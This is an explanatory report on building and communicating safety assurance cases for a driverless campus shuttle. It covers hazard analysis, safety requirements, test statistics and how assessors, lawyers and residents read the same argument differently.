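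The shuttle also has to detect when it reaches each limit in the ODD, but it may have no sensor for the condition itself. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that uses its automatic wipers to determine whether rain has become too heavy, with a cautious threshold. The shuttle could use a similar rain sensor to determine whether the road is dry, but the sensor would not detect water from a burst pipe.

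The developer then has to decide what the shuttle does once it leaves the ODD. Many vehicles hand control to a person, but this shuttle has no driver. Handovers can also be slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which a driver took around 35 seconds to steady the steering after taking over, and a shuttle at 25 km/h covers about 240 metres in that time. The sensible plan is for the shuttle to slow down and park clear of the crossing.

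### Finding the hazards

SACE concentrates on the system's decisions. The analyst breaks a scenario into steps, finds each point where the system makes a decision, and compares the real situation with the system's representation of it. These are some of the possible combinations at the shuttle's crossing.

| Pedestrian on the crossing? | Does the shuttle detect one? | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
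| Yes | Yes | Stops | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Keeps its speed | Collision |
| Yes | No | Keeps its speed | Collision |
| No | Yes | Brakes hard | Passengers may fall, or a cyclist may hit the shuttle from behind |
| No | No | Keeps its speed | Safe |

The two collisions need different remedies, because one comes from a bad decision and the other from a missed pedestrian. SACE nonetheless records them as one hazardous scenario, in which the shuttle approaches the crossing with a pedestrian on it and keeps its speed. It treats what the system believed as a possible cause to investigate later. The needless stop belongs in the table because engineers can usually make a detector miss fewer people by letting it raise more false alarms.

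Analysts can use several techniques to find what might go wrong. HAZOP, which applies a list of guidewords to each part of a design, can be used early because it needs only an outline of the system. The guideword "less" might prompt analysts to consider the shuttle seeing only two people in a group of three, and "other than" might prompt them to consider it mistaking a child for a bollard. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible" for autonomous systems. Failure modes and effects analysis, which examines the ways each component can fail, gives more specific results but can't be done until the designers have chosen the components. In another of Hawkins and colleagues' shuttle examples, the chosen cameras work poorly in strong, low sunlight, so the vehicle may drive too close to the footpath. The same glare could also hide someone on the crossing.

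No technique can show that the list of hazards is complete, so Chowdhury and colleagues would add a separate claim that the developer made its best effort to find more and found none. The developer has to support this claim by showing how thorough the search was, what it produced and how expert the searchers were. An assessor can check this more easily than an assurance that the list is complete. For the shuttle, watching the crossing at lunchtime for a week would probably add more hazards to the list than another meeting would.

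### Setting safety requirements

Before writing requirements, the developer needs a standard of acceptable risk, which SACE takes as given. According to SACE's guidance, a UK Law Commission consultation offered three comparisons for automated cars: a competent and careful driver, a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, and the average driver. None won a majority. The UN regulation uses the competent and careful driver.

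A developer can also express the standard as a number. Wagner and Carlan use fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of causes lead to a hazard, and give each cause a share of an overall risk budget. The developer can then see whether money is better spent on the camera or on the brakes, but the numbers can look more precise than the estimates behind them. A verbal comparison with a careful driver is closer to the legal test but is hard for a camera designer to use, so many developers will need both.

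Hawkins and colleagues advise writing requirements for the whole vehicle first. A requirement such as "When a pedestrian is on the crossing, the shuttle shall stop before reaching it" leaves the designers free to choose how, and preserves the purpose when they later divide the job among components. The shuttle's 12-metre stopping distance from 25 km/h allowed half a second for reaction. The developer might give 0.2 seconds of that to perception, 0.1 to the decision and 0.2 to the brakes taking hold. Each extra tenth of a second adds 0.7 metres, so if the sensor maker's camera needs 0.4 seconds instead of 0.2, the shuttle needs 13.4 metres to stop. To stop within 12 metres, either something else has to improve or the shuttle has to go slower.

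The developer has to choose a lower speed to allow for people who step out suddenly. With the same brakes, 19 km/h would be slow enough if somebody appeared eight metres ahead, but the shuttle would have to be down to 10 km/h if they appeared three metres ahead. Running the last 20 metres at 10 km/h instead of 25 adds a little over four seconds. The developer chooses 10 km/h whenever somebody is standing within two metres of the kerb or something blocks the view of the kerb.

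A system may need lower operating limits after a failure. Hawkins and colleagues describe a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors and continues at low speed to a safe place using its short-range ones. The alternative in SACE is to keep the normal speed but automate less, for example only lane keeping, which requires a driver to take over the rest.

### Splitting the top claim

The top claim can be split in several ways, and the choice affects what the reader will notice.

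Under SACE, the developer argues separately about operation inside and outside the ODD, then about the hazardous scenarios, and then about the requirements on smaller and smaller parts of the system. This structure suits engineers because each claim goes to the team that can support it. Wagner and Carlan split the claim into "Live It Right", about the company's safety culture and management, "Engineer It Right", about the design, and "Operate It Right", about the vehicle in use. The first branch will help a regulator who has more doubts about the company than about the vehicle's design.

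Chowdhury and colleagues turned the clauses of ISO 26262 into claims. They reversed the order of the standard's steps, because a later step, such as checking the safety concept, depends on an earlier one, such as analysing the hazards. This structure makes compliance easy to check. However, a claim such as "Safety plan exists" can be true of a shuttle that doesn't stop for people, so the argument also needs claims about the vehicle itself.

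For the shuttle, the developer follows SACE and then works through the chain from perception to braking. The following argument for the pedestrian hazard uses invented figures.

- Goal 1: The risk that the shuttle strikes a pedestrian at the crossing is acceptably low.
  - Context: fixed campus route, daylight, dry road, speed up to 25 km/h; comparison with a competent and careful driver.
  - Strategy: argue separately over people already crossing, people who step out suddenly, equipment failures and operation outside the ODD.
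    - Goal 2: The shuttle stops for a pedestrian who is already crossing when it is 20 metres away.
      - Strategy: argue over perception, decision and braking.
        - Goal 2.1: The shuttle detects the pedestrian from at least 20 metres away, with no more than one miss in 1,000 approaches.
          - Solutions: detector test report; review of the training and test data.
        - Goal 2.2: The software orders full braking within 0.1 seconds of a detection.
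          - Solutions: proof of the decision rule; timing tests.
        - Goal 2.3: From 25 km/h, the shuttle stops within 10 metres of the order to brake.
          - Solution: track test report.
    - Goal 3: The shuttle stops for a pedestrian who steps out suddenly three metres or more ahead.
      - Goal 3.1: It slows to 10 km/h near the crossing when somebody is within two metres of the kerb or something blocks its view.
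        - Solutions: simulation report; survey of the route.
      - Goal 3.2: From 10 km/h, it stops within three metres of a pedestrian coming into view.
        - Solution: track test report.
    - Goal 4: If a sensor or brake circuit fails, the shuttle stops before the crossing.
      - Solutions: fault tree; tests with deliberately disabled parts.
    - Goal 5: If rain or darkness takes the shuttle outside its ODD, it recognises this and parks clear of the crossing.
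      - Solution: tests at the boundary of the ODD.

The shuttle travels about two metres in the 0.3 seconds it needs to perceive and decide, and another ten while braking, so it needs 12 metres to stop. If it detects somebody at 20 metres, it has eight metres to spare.

The lower goals still do not fully establish Goal 1. A child five metres back from the kerb could start running towards the road, at four metres per second, when the shuttle is 12 metres away. The child would enter the two-metre strip 0.75 seconds later. By then the shuttle would be less than seven metres from the crossing and still doing 25 km/h, so it could not stop in time. The developer could widen the strip, but it would have to show that the shuttle reliably detects people further from the road. Alternatively, the shuttle could slow down on every approach, which would add a few seconds each time and make the part of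 Goal 3.1 about detecting people at the kerb unnecessary.

Even then, the developer has to explain why the remaining risk, such as somebody stepping out two metres ahead of the vehicle, is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues note that the people who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people exposed to it. Here, engineers and campus management make that judgement and students crossing the road bear the risk, which is a good reason to put the explanation in writing.

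### Evidence for perception, decision and braking

The perception claim is the hardest to support. Paterson and colleagues describe a detector that draws boxes around objects in a camera image and labels them, and another program that tracks the objects and passes them to the decision software. The shuttle could miss a pedestrian, record one on the road as being on the pavement, or mislabel a child. The tracker can also hold only a limited number of objects, so it has to discard some.

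AMLAS begins with the detector's role in the vehicle, because a detector with 99% accuracy may be safe in one vehicle and dangerous in another. The developer then translates the vehicle's safety requirement into one for the detector and shows that the two are equivalent. If the shuttle's camera produces images 1,920 pixels wide and has a 60-degree view, a child 1.1 metres tall appears about 90 pixels high at a distance of 20 metres. An engineer might therefore require the detector to find everybody at least 90 pixels high. But a child crouching on the crossing might be only 60 pixels high, so the detector could meet its requirement while the shuttle failed to meet the original one.

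The developer next addresses the data, which largely replace a detailed specification. If the training images include no wheelchair users, nothing else specifies that the detector should count a wheelchair user as a pedestrian. The developer then justifies how it trained the model, tests the model on images not used in training, and checks that the detector still works once installed in the shuttle. That check might reveal that the windscreen reflects the dashboard on bright mornings.

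The decision claim is easier to prove, provided that the developer uses a written rule and not another learned model. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the software has a stated property in every case the model covers. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, thought it possible in principle to state useful properties for some learned planning systems, but warned that vision systems may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for safety. For example, researchers can prove that small changes to one particular image will not alter the detector's answer, but this does not show that the detector will recognise the next person to reach the crossing.

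A proof also depends on the developer stating the right property. If the rule requires the shuttle to brake for anyone "on the crossing", the software may satisfy the proved property and still not brake for someone who crosses a metre outside the painted lines.

Braking is the easiest of the three because each test gives a distance, not just a pass or a failure. Suppose 30 stops from 25 km/h average 9.2 metres after the order to brake, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The ten-metre limit is then four standard deviations above the average. The developer can also use the physics of speed, load and grip to help predict stops it has not tested, but it still has to test with a full load and with tyres worn to the maintenance limit.

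### What clean trials can support

A detector either finds the pedestrian or misses, so the developer has to count. Let *p* be the chance of a miss in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for a small *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

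because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 1,000. It cannot claim anything better from these trials alone. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would then need around 4,700 trials.

The formula applies only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Moving the same dummy across the same spot 3,000 times on one sunny afternoon is closer to one trial than to 3,000. Consecutive camera images aren't independent either, because glare that hides a person in one image will usually hide them in the next. The shuttle's eight spare metres give a camera that takes ten images a second about 11 more chances to detect someone. If each image independently had a one-in-ten chance of missing the person, the chance of 11 misses in a row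 would be one in 100 billion, but glare makes such a run much more likely. If the developer retrains the detector after trial 2,500, the earlier results come from a different detector.

One miss in 1,000 is also a modest claim. If the shuttle has to stop for 200 people a day, that rate allows a miss every five days on average. Most misses would not end in a collision, since people look where they are going, but the developer would need evidence for that too.

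Claims about accidents require even more operating hours. To support a claim of fewer than one accident per million hours, again with 95% confidence, the developer needs about three million hours without an accident. Twenty shuttles running ten hours a day, every day, accumulate 73,000 hours a year, so the test would take about 41 years, and students would be exposed to the risk throughout. A single accident during the test would extend it to about 65 years.

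Wagner and Carlan respond by no longer requiring conclusive proof before launch. Under what they call "positive trust balance", a company decides to deploy based on testing, rigorous engineering, a good safety culture and a commitment to learn from operation. Given the 41 years, something like this seems unavoidable, but the first people to use the crossing then bear some of the uncertainty. Wagner and Carlan warn companies not to set low initial goals with the excuse that later updates will fix the problems.

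### How simulation, track tests and design analysis fill the gap

Simulation covers many combinations of conditions and lets engineers start testing before the shuttle exists. The 3/*n* formula still applies, but it bounds the failure rate in the simulator, not on the road.

Bloomfield and colleagues ask developers to justify the purpose of each kind of simulation and their trust in both the modelled behaviour and the software running it. Developers should make tests as repeatable as they can. They also have to justify any changes made to the vehicle's software to run it in the simulator, because the tested software then differs slightly from the software on the road. Developers can reduce the gap by feeding recordings from the real camera into the simulation, but a recording cannot show what the camera would have seen if the vehicle had braked earlier.

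Track tests can check the simulator against the real vehicle, but they are few and take place in a controlled setting. The developer has to argue that a foam dummy on empty tarmac resembles a real pedestrian, such as a student in a dark coat in front of a hedge, closely enough for the test results to apply.

Design analysis can support claims of much lower failure rates than direct testing can, because it combines evidence about separate parts. Suppose the shuttle has a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. Showing this rate by testing the two sensors together would take three million trials without a joint miss, compared with 3,000 trials without a miss for each sensor tested separately.

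The combined failure rate depends almost entirely on whether the camera and lidar fail independently. Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers not to assume independence and to use experimental data on joint failures where they can. If the lidar misses one in ten of the people whom the camera misses, perhaps because a hedge hides them from both, the combined rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Two identical cameras help even less because they share the same weaknesses, and two detectors trained on the same photographs may well have similar blind spots.

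### Recording the assumptions

Each piece of evidence depends on assumptions, and the developer should write them down beside the claims they affect. For the shuttle, these assumptions might include the following.

| Assumption | What depends on it | A sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The people in the test data resemble those who use the crossing | Detection rate | The shuttle brakes late for somebody carrying a cello |
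| Staff replace tyres and brakes on schedule | Stopping distance | Stops grow longer over several weeks |
| Camera and lidar seldom miss the same person | Combined miss rate | Logs show both losing sight of somebody at once |
| The rain sensor notices a wet road | Staying within the ODD | Wheels slip while the sensor reports dry weather |

The developer can record an assumption as a single sentence or argue for it. A sentence is enough for something the campus can easily check, such as the tyre schedule, but an assumption that much of the case depends on needs a supporting argument. SACE uses small black squares in the diagram to mark places, such as the list of hazards, where the developer must provide a confidence argument, a separate argument for trusting that part of the case.

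The last column of the table follows a practice that Wagner and Carlan take from UL 4600. While evidence supports a claim, a safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold that shows when the claim may be false. Writing the indicator together with the assumption is also a useful test of the assumption, which is probably too vague if nobody can think of an observation that would show it to be wrong. Wagner and Carlan concede that defining indicators for a whole case takes a lot of time.

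### Uncertainty about AI components

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) ask what it would take to assure AI-based systems to a level comparable with conventional ones. They trace the gap in assurance to uncertainty in the assurance argument and look for the causes of that uncertainty. They propose extending conventional safety methods and combining the extensions in a single framework, which they expect to narrow the gap but not close it.

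For the shuttle, one source of such uncertainty is the requirement itself. A person can usually tell whether somebody at the kerb is about to cross or just checking a phone, but nobody can write that judgement down completely. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what they specify a "semantic gap", and consider it often larger for autonomous systems than for traditional ones. Training data add to the problem because they illustrate "about to cross" only through examples. A colour camera image contains more than six million numbers, so even a huge collection of images covers a tiny part of what the camera could see.

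There is no accepted standard for how much testing is enough. One competent developer could stop at 3,000 trials and another at 30,000, and both could describe their coverage as sufficient. More trials would reduce doubt about how often the detector fails in the conditions tested, but not about whether those were the right conditions to test.

Some of these doubts are very hard to remove, so Bloomfield and colleagues recommend designs that need less trust in any one learned component. The shuttle could have a simple monitor, separate from the detector, that applies the brakes whenever the lidar finds a solid object in its path, however the detector classifies it. The developer could then base more of the argument on a device that engineers can analyse by traditional means, but would have to accept some needless stops for cardboard boxes. The monitor would also not react to a pedestrian still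 on the pavement, so the shuttle would still need the learned software to predict who will step out, or would have to drive more slowly.

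## Why readers with different expertise understand the same case differently

The shuttle's safety case will go to people who did not help write it. Goal 2.1 of the invented case is the claim that the shuttle detects a pedestrian on the crossing from at least 20 metres away, with no more than one miss in 1,000 approaches. Suppose the developer writes in the supporting test report that it "validated the detector with 95% confidence" in 3,000 trials without a miss. Five readers could each reasonably interpret that statement differently.

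| Reader | How they may read the claim | What they may ask |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | A failure rate to combine with others in a fault tree | Does the lidar miss the same people? |
| Machine-learning engineer | A result for one version of the detector on one set of images | Which kinds of people and weather did the images leave out? |
| Vehicle inspector | A performance limit to check on a track | Where does the dummy stand, and what counts as a failure? |
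| Lawyer | A statement for which the company may have to answer in court | Does "pedestrian" include somebody on a scooter? |
| Local resident | One person in 1,000 goes unseen | Will it hit me? |

Thirty track runs without a miss could falsely reassure the inspector. A detector that missed one pedestrian in 100, ten times the permitted rate, would still complete 30 runs without a miss about 74% of the time.

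The resident could end up too worried. If they step out in front of the shuttle 400 times a year, they might calculate that it will fail to see them once every two and a half years. The arithmetic is correct, but a "miss" in this claim includes detecting a pedestrian at 18 metres, which is late by the developer's standard but still leaves enough room for the shuttle to stop, since it needs only 12 metres.

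A safety engineer and a lawyer may disagree about whether an assurance case should state how often the system fails to detect pedestrians. The engineer will probably take a stated miss rate as a sign of careful work, while the lawyer may see a written record that the company expected the system to miss people. If the lawyer persuades the company to write "reliably detects pedestrians" instead, the claim no longer gives a number that anyone can use in a fault tree.

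### Words with several meanings

"Safe" causes the most trouble because everybody already uses the word. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) contrasts the engineering meaning with dictionary definitions. Engineers generally mean freedom from unacceptable risk, so they expect some risk to remain. The Cambridge Dictionary describes safety as not being in danger or at risk, and Ballantine's Law Dictionary defines "safe" as "out of harm's way", keeping phrases such as "reasonably safe" for the weaker sense. The developer, the lawyer and the resident can therefore all agree that the shuttle must be safe and not realize until after a collision that they meant different things.

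European rules only partly clarify what "safety" means. Nolte and colleagues found that neither the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles nor UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars whose driver must be ready to take over, defines "safety" or "risk". Both define "unreasonable risk", and the surrounding text implies that safety is meant in the engineer's relative sense. They warn that rules written with absolute safety in mind could leave developers legally exposed or keep the technology off the road, since no developer can foresee everything that can happen in open traffic.

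People also differ over what counts as harm. Nolte and colleagues start from the technical definition, which covers injury and damage to property or the environment, but would widen it to include harm to other things people value, such as mobility. If a shuttle blocks the only wheelchair ramp for ten minutes, nobody is injured, but a resident who uses the ramp may still consider this harm.

"Validated" means different things to systems engineers and machine-learning engineers. Systems engineers validate a product by checking that it meets the real need. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" during development to compare versions of a model and choose its settings, before the final test on new images. A machine-learning engineer could therefore truthfully call a detector validated before its final test, and the inspector would probably assume that testing was over.

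"Confidence" is even easier to misread because it has two technical meanings. The detector gives each object it finds a confidence score, but a score of 0.95 does not necessarily mean that it is right 95% of the time. In the test report, 95% is the confidence level for the upper limit on the miss rate, calculated from 3,000 trials without a miss. A resident may think 95% means that the developer is 95% sure the shuttle is safe, but neither the score nor the test statistic supports that reading.

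Specialists also disagree about the purpose of a safety case. In *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues (2023) summarised discussions among 39 participants from 30 organisations and recorded conflicting views on this question. An official who sees the case as an application for a certificate will look for whatever the rules require, while an engineer who sees it as a tool for managing risk will look for unresolved problems and may welcome finding them.

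### Context that insiders leave out

People who work on a system share knowledge that they no longer notice. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that developers, managers and safety engineers often rely on this knowledge to follow their own argument, and that certification agencies and approval authorities lack it. In their experience, it often concerns a company's own concepts, terms and abbreviations. The team included engineers from the truck maker MAN and the testing company TÜV SÜD, so they had seen the problem from both sides. They did not measure how often it occurs.

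The word "approach" in Goal 2.1 could be one of these terms. Inside the company, it might mean the shuttle coming towards the crossing while somebody is on it. An outsider could take it to mean every time the shuttle passes. If somebody is on the crossing in only one pass out of 20, one miss in 1,000 passes is one miss for every 50 times the shuttle has to detect someone. The outsider's version is therefore 20 times weaker than the claim the developer meant to make.

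Writing the context down does not always settle the matter. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, found that definitions of the context box in GSN allow several interpretations. For the shuttle, a box containing "dry road" could mean any of these:

- The developer asserts that the shuttle runs only on dry roads. Somebody has to check this, because the argument fails if it is false.
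- The developer is limiting the claim to dry roads. There is nothing to check, but the claim offers no reassurance when it rains.
- The developer is referring the reader to a document about road conditions. The effect on the argument depends on what the reader finds there.

A campus manager who reads the context box as an assertion may believe someone has established that the shuttle stays in its depot when it rains, although the author may have meant only to limit the claim. Graydon found that the authorities on GSN were inconsistent. Under the community standard, authors were not to use context to support the validity of a claim. But a method by Hawkins and colleagues, which separates the safety argument from the confidence argument, required context to be "true". A list of hazards, for example, had to be complete and correct. Graydon warned that readers who do not share an understanding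 of context may place too much confidence in the safety claim.

### Unfamiliar notation and long cases

A newcomer can misread a GSN diagram even though it has few symbols. An arrow from a claim to a test report means that the report supports the claim, whereas an arrow in a flow chart usually leads to the next step. A lawyer used to flow charts might conclude that the developer made the claim first and ran the tests afterwards.

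A large assurance case is hard to review even for people who know the symbols. If each claim splits into three, for five levels below the top claim, the case has 364 claims. Reading them at two minutes each would take about 12 hours, not including the test reports. Most specialists will sensibly read the branch they know, so they may all miss an error in how two branches fit together.

For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed people who work with assurance cases about these difficulties. Of the 45 people they invited, nine agreed to take part: two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from a US federal agency and two university researchers. Seven of the nine mentioned that the structure of a case helps developers and assessors communicate. One assessor described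 a case as a way of presenting design work to "somebody who doesn't know anything about it".

In a follow-up survey, participants rated the importance of each benefit and challenge from 1 to 5. Communication averaged 3.86, and ease of engaging with the diagrams averaged 3.14, the lowest of the four benefits. Participants ranked navigating and understanding a large case as the most important challenge. Five participants recommended combining diagrams with text and tables.

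The ratings are weak evidence. The averages are consistent with seven answers, not nine, so the gap between 3.86 and 3.14 is five points in total, and two people could have produced it. Those who accepted the invitation may also have been keener on safety cases than those who did not. None of the nine was a lawyer or a member of the public.

A larger survey covered how 52 practitioners in 15 countries and 11 fields manage safety evidence. They structured it with text more often than diagrams, and mostly checked its completeness by hand. These practices may reflect habit or a customer's demands as much as what practitioners find easiest to understand. Even some experienced users dislike structured notation; four of the 19 people interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) expressed negative opinions of it.

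### Experiments on diagrams and text

Like Kelly, SCSC bases its view that GSN makes safety arguments easier to understand on adopters' experience. Testing this would require giving one group of readers a GSN diagram and another the same argument in prose, then comparing what they understood. Published experiments of this kind are very hard to find, and the nearest ones use other diagrams or other subjects.

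de la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models*, tested 16 computing students on excerpts from an aviation software standard and a railway one. Each student worked with the text of one standard and with diagrams of the other, drawn in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a common notation in software design. For each task they answered seven questions, which required them to identify 11 things the standard demanded. Their average score, which combined accuracy and completeness, was 17% higher with diagrams. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), and seven of the 16 did not find the diagrams easy to understand. In an earlier pilot with 15 students, de la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2016) had found a gain in understanding of only 2% and a 24% loss in efficiency, a measure that also takes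 account of time.

Research on security risks does not clearly favor graphical or written formats either. *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models* (Volden-Freberg and Erdogan, 2019) found that people understood graphical and written risk notes equally well but spent 23% less time per task with the graphical ones. In another experiment, 61 professionals found information about security risks more accurately and completely in tables than in two kinds of diagram.

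These experiments mostly measured how well people could find information. A reader of a safety case also has to notice what is missing, such as the child who starts running from beyond the shuttle's two-metre strip. A diagram might make that gap easier to see by laying out the lower claims side by side, but it might also make the argument look finished. Researchers could test this by removing a necessary claim from the shuttle's case, giving the case to assessors, lawyers and residents as either GSN or prose, and counting how many notice the omission.

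The evidence that plain explanations help is somewhat better. In *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), 25 practitioners, mostly software developers, rated requirements derived from regulation before and after seeing a plain-language explanation. Average self-rated comprehension rose from 3.29 to 4.17, and confidence in acting on the requirements rose from 2.44 to 3.42. The share of cases in which they identified a concern rose from 40% to 59%, which matters more because it reflects problems they spotted rather than how well they felt they understood. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the requirements a second time.

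Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, proposes making understanding an explicit part of the decision, so that it can be assessed and defended. That would include what developers, assessors and decision makers understand about the system's behaviour, the evidence, the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. Bloomfield is concerned that software can now produce documents that look coherent but that nobody has understood. A polished 364-claim case is becoming weaker evidence that engineers have thought about each claim.

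### Connecting what the shuttle perceives, decides and does

Even readers who agree on the words and know the notation face a technical difficulty. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a rule that a vehicle should stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees. The rule is about people and streets, but to verify it, engineers have to consider how the system perceives a pedestrian in its sensor signals, what it decides to do, and how it carries out the decision. They specify each of these in different terms. Leahy and colleagues think verification may be feasible at each level, but connecting the levels is much harder.

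The word "detection" could cause this problem in the shuttle. Suppose the detector's test report counts a success if the detector finds the person in any one image. To avoid braking for shadows, the decision software brakes only after the detector finds the person in three images in a row. The detector might find somebody standing partly behind a hedge in only every second image. The test report would record a detection, but the shuttle would not brake, even though the test report, the proof of the decision rule and the braking tests could all be accurate.

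Each specialist could check and approve their own branch. The inspector might miss the problem too, because a dummy on open tarmac would show up in every image. Somebody has to ask the perception and decision teams what each means by "detection", and the case has to make clear that their definitions should match.

The same difficulty arises higher up the argument. Leahy and colleagues give the example of requiring fewer than one accident per million hours, which engineers must translate into reliability requirements for sensors, control systems and other parts. They call for research into how to verify that such translations are correct and complete. A resident understands the accident rate and a camera designer understands the requirement for the camera, but the reasoning that connects the two may make sense only to the safety engineer who wrote it.

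Leahy and colleagues also call for assurance arguments that can take several forms, each suited to a particular audience. They expect investors, insurers, users and bystanders to join developers, regulators and certification agencies as readers. In their account, safety cases replaced all-purpose standards with an argument about a particular system, and the next step is to fit the argument to the reader. A user may want some insight into how the shuttle behaves without the detail a developer needs. This is a research goal from a working group of specialists, who did not test whether readers given different forms would make better judgements. Fraunhofer IESE's *GSN with safeTbox*, a page about a commercial tool for building safety cases, still lists separate views for approval, certification and monitoring as future research.

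### Four kinds of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works: its owner keeps it secret, they lack the technical skill to read it, or large-scale machine learning does not match the way humans reason. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) adds a reason specific to machines in open physical settings, where behaviour emerges from interactions that nobody can fully reproduce in a laboratory. For example, students might learn that the shuttle always stops and begin to step onto the crossing without looking, which would change the conditions that the developer tested it for.

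Eriksson used these categories to analyse the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles. The table pairs each category with the most directly relevant part of the EU approval system.

| Source of opacity | Example from the shuttle | Response in the EU system |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The sensor maker keeps its training images private | The manufacturer has to document the system for the authority |
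| Lack of expertise | A lawyer cannot read the detector's code | A technical service can assess the system for the authority |
| Machine learning | Engineers can inspect every number in the detector but cannot say why it missed a student in a dark coat | Scenario tests judge the behaviour of the whole system instead of the workings of each component |
| Open physical settings | People change how they cross because the shuttle is there | The ODD limits where the vehicle runs, and on-road tests and monitoring after sale show how it behaves there |

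Technical services help only if somebody in the system has the expertise. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that British regulators from several industries told a workshop they were short of technical specialists and struggled to recruit people with AI backgrounds. People outside the approval process have even less help. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), based on interviews with 16 American drivers, found that drivers of semi-autonomous cars develop their own theories of why the car behaves as it does.

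Scenario tests let an authority approve a detector that nobody can fully explain. This is practical, but the authority knows only how the shuttle behaved in the tested scenarios and has to infer how it will behave in others. Eriksson concludes that the EU process leaves this uncertainty unresolved at approval, and that both the rules and the technology keep being adjusted after vehicles reach the market, which makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment. Some uncertainty would remain under any process, because demonstrating a very low accident rate before launch would take decades, but that doesn't justify leaving residents to find out for themselves that they are part of the test.

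### Information that readers never receive

An assessor who understands a claim may still be unable to judge it without the evidence. If the assessor asks what "approach" means in Goal 2.1, the developer can explain it in a sentence. But a better explanation cannot replace the 3,000 sets of test images if the sensor maker refuses to release them because a competitor could learn from them.

The developer can be in the same position. If the sensor maker supplies an overall miss rate but withholds the individual results as a trade secret, the developer cannot tell whether most of the misses involved children, or whether the lidar missed the same people as the camera. The resulting gap in the safety case will look like poor explanation, but plainer language would only hide it.

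The public usually sees the least of an assurance case. Loba and colleagues note that manufacturers often publish safety reports that leave the argument implicit. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, published the structure of its argument in a form close to GSN, but not the evidence for its claims. A resident could therefore follow Aurora's reasoning but not check whether the claims were true.

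Information about vehicles already in use can be just as hard to obtain. Avenoso (2026), who directs the road safety campaign group the European Transport Safety Council, objects in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that European approval authorities receive reports of failures and near-collisions involving driver-assistance systems, but researchers and the public cannot see them. There may be good reasons to withhold some details, such as a driver's identity, but those reasons do not obviously apply to a count of how often a system failed to brake.

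Secrecy also makes misunderstandings more likely. People interviewed by Cheng and colleagues said that practitioners share few real cases because many safety-critical fields are sensitive, which makes it harder to learn how to construct a good argument. Officials also see few examples, so an official reviewing the shuttle's case may never have seen a good assurance case.

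## Presenting one case to several kinds of reader

A developer must give the inspector, the lawyer and the resident the same argument, because the authority's decision has to rest on one, but can vary its length and wording. SCSC expects a documented argument to be comprehensible to everyone with a stake in the case, which is difficult to achieve in a single document. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) argues that a better process will improve safety cases more than new notations or tools will. Most of the practical methods for reaching different readers do concern process, starting with a meeting.

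### Agreeing terms and writing the summary

For *The many faces of safety cases* (2023), Stålhane and Myklebust interviewed 35 risk experts from 17 companies and organisations, most of them Norwegian or Swedish. Thirteen of the 17 wanted work on the safety case to start as early as possible, but only three developed it continuously alongside the product. Stålhane and Myklebust advise developers to write in vocabulary their readers already use and to involve the assessor early, because projects make many important decisions near the start. None of the companies built AI systems, and the interviewees did not include the software developers or mechanical engineers who do the practical work.

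The shuttle's developer might spend half a day with the assessor, a city official and the campus manager before running the first detector trial. They would need to settle questions such as these:

- What is an "approach"? The shuttle comes towards the crossing while somebody is on it.
- What is a "miss"? The shuttle has not detected the person by the time it is 20 metres away.
- Which trials count? The developer runs 3,000, spread over several months, with adults, children and wheelchair users.
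- What happens after a miss? The developer reports it and continues to about 4,700 trials, the number that would then support the same claim.

The last answer is much easier to agree on before anybody has seen a result, because after a miss the developer has a strong reason to find something wrong with that particular trial. The minutes should record that the assessor has agreed only on what would be enough, not that the shuttle achieves it.

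The developer can then draft a one-page summary of the decision it wants. Myklebust, Stålhane and Wu (2022), in *Agile safety case for vehicle trial operations*, adapted a British specification for vehicle trials, PAS 1881, and added a chapter for this purpose. It gives the main results together with any reservations, failures to comply and conditions on use. The shuttle's summary might read:

> The developer asks for permission to run one driverless shuttle on the campus route, in daylight, on dry roads and at up to 25 km/h. The main hazard is striking a pedestrian at the crossing. Tests support the claim that the shuttle stops for people who are already crossing when it is 20 metres away. The one open problem is that a child running from more than two metres back may reach the road before the shuttle can stop. The developer proposes slowing the shuttle to 10 km/h on every approach to the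 crossing. The campus must replace worn tyres on schedule and keep the shuttle in its depot when the road is wet.

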